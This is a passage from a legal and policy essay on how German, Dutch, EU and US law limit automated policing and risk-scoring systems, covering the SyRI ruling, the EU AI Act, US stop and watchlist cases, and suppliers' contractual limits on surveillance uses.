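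A federal bill from May 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*, is an attempt to write these limits into law. It would let the Federal Criminal Police Office combine and analyse its data only if facts suggested that somebody had committed a listed serious offence, or would commit one within a foreseeable period and in a roughly specified way. The bill would allow the software to rank and weight search criteria, but not to develop or use discriminatory algorithms. No decision that harmed someone could rest on the automated analysis alone.

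The bill would also let the office train self-learning systems on real people's data when anonymous data would not be enough. Its main section on data analysis has no equivalent of paragraph 194, so it does not specifically prevent a system from changing its weights while in use. The head of the office, a deputy or a legally qualified member of staff, rather than a judge, would approve each analysis. This approval would cover running the software on a case, not putting a new version into effect.

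The Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system that combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the judges could not check how the system worked or whether it discriminated. The government argued that fraudsters would adapt if it revealed the indicators, much as US Customs and Border Protection argues about smugglers' routes. It also did not automatically tell people when the system had produced a risk report about them.

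The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling had found fault with the safeguards in the SyRI law but left the Dutch parliament free to pass a new law with better ones. In 2024 parliament passed another law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### What the EU's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than these rulings by banning one type of prediction outright. Since 2 February 2025, nobody in the EU may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

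Owen's score would probably fall under the ban if it alone determined whom the police visited. His old arrest for shoplifting is a verifiable fact, but it does not link him to any crime the police are now investigating. If an officer also had to assess Owen separately, the city could argue that the prediction no longer rested "solely" on profiling. If that argument succeeded, the Act would treat the software as high-risk and allow it under certain conditions. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the officer's assessment adds anything to the score.

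Developers must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The agency must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system keeps learning after its release, the Act also requires its developers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible.

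Under the AI Act, the system must be reassessed for compliance after a "substantial modification". Changes to a self-learning system are exempt if the supplier planned and documented them in the original assessment. A supplier could state in advance that the software will retrain every night and keep its error rate within certain limits. Within those limits, it could give more weight to police contacts and flag Owen's neighbour without a new assessment. The Act thus allows criteria to change in ways planned beforehand, whereas the CJEU required the criteria for passengers to be pre-determined. For most police systems, the supplier also carries out the assessment itself.

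Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest, and lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, so the original date is no longer reliable. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so much of what intelligence agencies do falls outside it.

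### Suspicion and high-impact AI in the United States

Under American constitutional law, whether the police may stop a particular person depends mostly on whether they have a good enough reason, and little on who wrote the criteria. To stop someone briefly, an officer needs reasonable suspicion based on specific facts that the officer can explain.

The Supreme Court addressed profiles in United States v. Sokolow (1989). Federal agents stopped Andrew Sokolow at Honolulu airport after he had paid $2,100 for two tickets with a roll of $20 bills, spent 48 hours in Miami and checked no luggage. He also matched a profile of drug couriers. The justices upheld the stop. They said the agent had to name the facts behind the suspicion, but those facts still counted as evidence even if they also appeared in a profile.

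If software had chosen Sokolow, the same reasoning would require an officer to explain what was suspicious about his trip, because a score of 87 would not be a fact about anything he did. This requirement protects people reasonably well when an officer relies openly on the flag. It does much less when the officer finds a traffic violation to justify the stop instead, as in the Border Patrol's "whisper" stops, and it does nothing for people whom an agency scores but never stops. A judge reviewing one stop would also have no particular reason to ask whether the software had flagged half as many drivers the year before.

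A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer people an appeal. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An agency could therefore try to avoid the rules by arguing that officers treat a score as only one factor among many. The memorandum excludes national-security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. A later administration could also withdraw the memorandum without asking Congress, as happened to the Biden administration's version.

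Some cities have banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, did so in 2020, and Oakland followed in early 2021. New Orleans banned both predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020, but in 2022, after a rise in violent crime, its council allowed police to use facial recognition again for serious offences. A city's ban also binds only the city, so the Border Patrol can still flag a driver who lives there.

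### Notice and appeal for people on a list

People can challenge a listing only if they know about it. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, was abroad on business when he learned that he was on the No Fly List, the part of the terrorist watchlist that bars people from flying. He said FBI agents offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government took him off the list. It then argued that the case was over, and gave a written assurance that it would not list him again based on the information it had at the time.

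In March 2024, more than ten years after Fikre sued, the Supreme Court unanimously let FBI v. Fikre continue. The government had not shown that it would keep Fikre off the No Fly List if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. An agency therefore can't necessarily avoid a ruling on its criteria by removing the person who sues. But the justices did not decide whether the original listing was lawful or require the government to publish its criteria.

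Americans on the No Fly List can ask the government to confirm that they are on it, and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons. The government normally will not say whether someone is on the rest of the watchlist. Travelers who get searched at every airport may suspect they are listed, but they have no way to rebut the reasons.

EU law gives a stronger right to reasons, but governments do not always respect it. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes how Hungary treats foreigners whom its security agencies consider dangerous. The agencies' opinion binds the immigration authority, but the reasons are secret even from that authority. Judges can read the file, but the person concerned cannot answer undisclosed allegations. The CJEU ruled in 2013 that a government can limit the right to reasons only as far as strictly necessary. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee,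 which has fought such cases for seven years, and presents the latest ruling as further support for the right to know.

Matevžič's account involves no software, but the Hungarian immigration authority is in much the same position as an officer who receives an unexplained score and is not allowed to reject it. Under the test for autonomy, the security agencies make the decisions, not the authority.

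### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier can refuse to allow a use that the law permits. Anthropic's agreement with the US Defense Department ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, the department demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. It said it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance, which it called illegal, and that a private company should not decide how the military carries out lawful operations.

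American agencies can often buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine this data into profiles of millions of people. A contract that allowed all lawful uses might therefore permit such profiling. Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

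Anthropic kept its limits but lost a major customer. The department quickly reached an agreement with OpenAI, which later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay an agency or draw public attention, but the agency can look for another supplier or run a downloadable model on its own computers.

Suppliers may also not know how their customers use their services. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry after journalists reported that the military was using its cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, but the company did not enforce them in this case until the reports appeared.

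The department's argument about private companies has some merit. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers, who could loosen the limits as easily as they imposed them. If a limit on domestic surveillance is worth having, a law that applied to every supplier would make it more secure.

### Fixed criteria, supervised change or prohibition

The strictest way to keep people in charge of the criteria is to keep the criteria fixed. An agency would write its rules, publish them or show them to a judge, and change them only through a formal decision. A lawyer could then find out exactly why the system flagged a client. But fixed rules do not prevent feedback, as the Los Angeles points for police contacts showed. They also become outdated as smugglers change their routes, and they preserve the prejudices of whoever wrote them. The CJEU requires regular updates in paragraph 201, so it did not ask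 for permanently fixed criteria.

Supervised change allows software to propose new criteria as long as a person approves them. This is probably the best reading of the CJEU's ruling, and it would let an agency correct a rule that keeps flagging innocent people. However, approval can become a formality. A law could reduce that risk by giving a new version no legal effect until a named official had signed its entry in the change log. The AI Act's exception for planned changes would need to be narrower, so that approving a retraining method did not count as approving every result.

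The case for a ban is strongest where a flag can deprive someone of their liberty and the predicted crime is rare. The tools that Pollanen examined would be wrong about most of the people they flagged for pretrial detention, and better supervision would not change that. A ban is also simpler to check than a duty to supervise, because an inspector only has to find the software in use. But a ban gives up any benefits of the software, and officers would go back to hunches, which in Philadelphia were less accurate than an algorithm. Bans also depend heavily on definitions, such as the meaning of "solely" in the AI Act.

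A legislature can set different rules for different uses. It could ban detention based on a predicted crime, allow scores that lead to a stop or search to change only under supervision, and regulate systems that only offer people help more lightly. The lighter rules would need a limit on function creep like the one in the passenger-data ruling.
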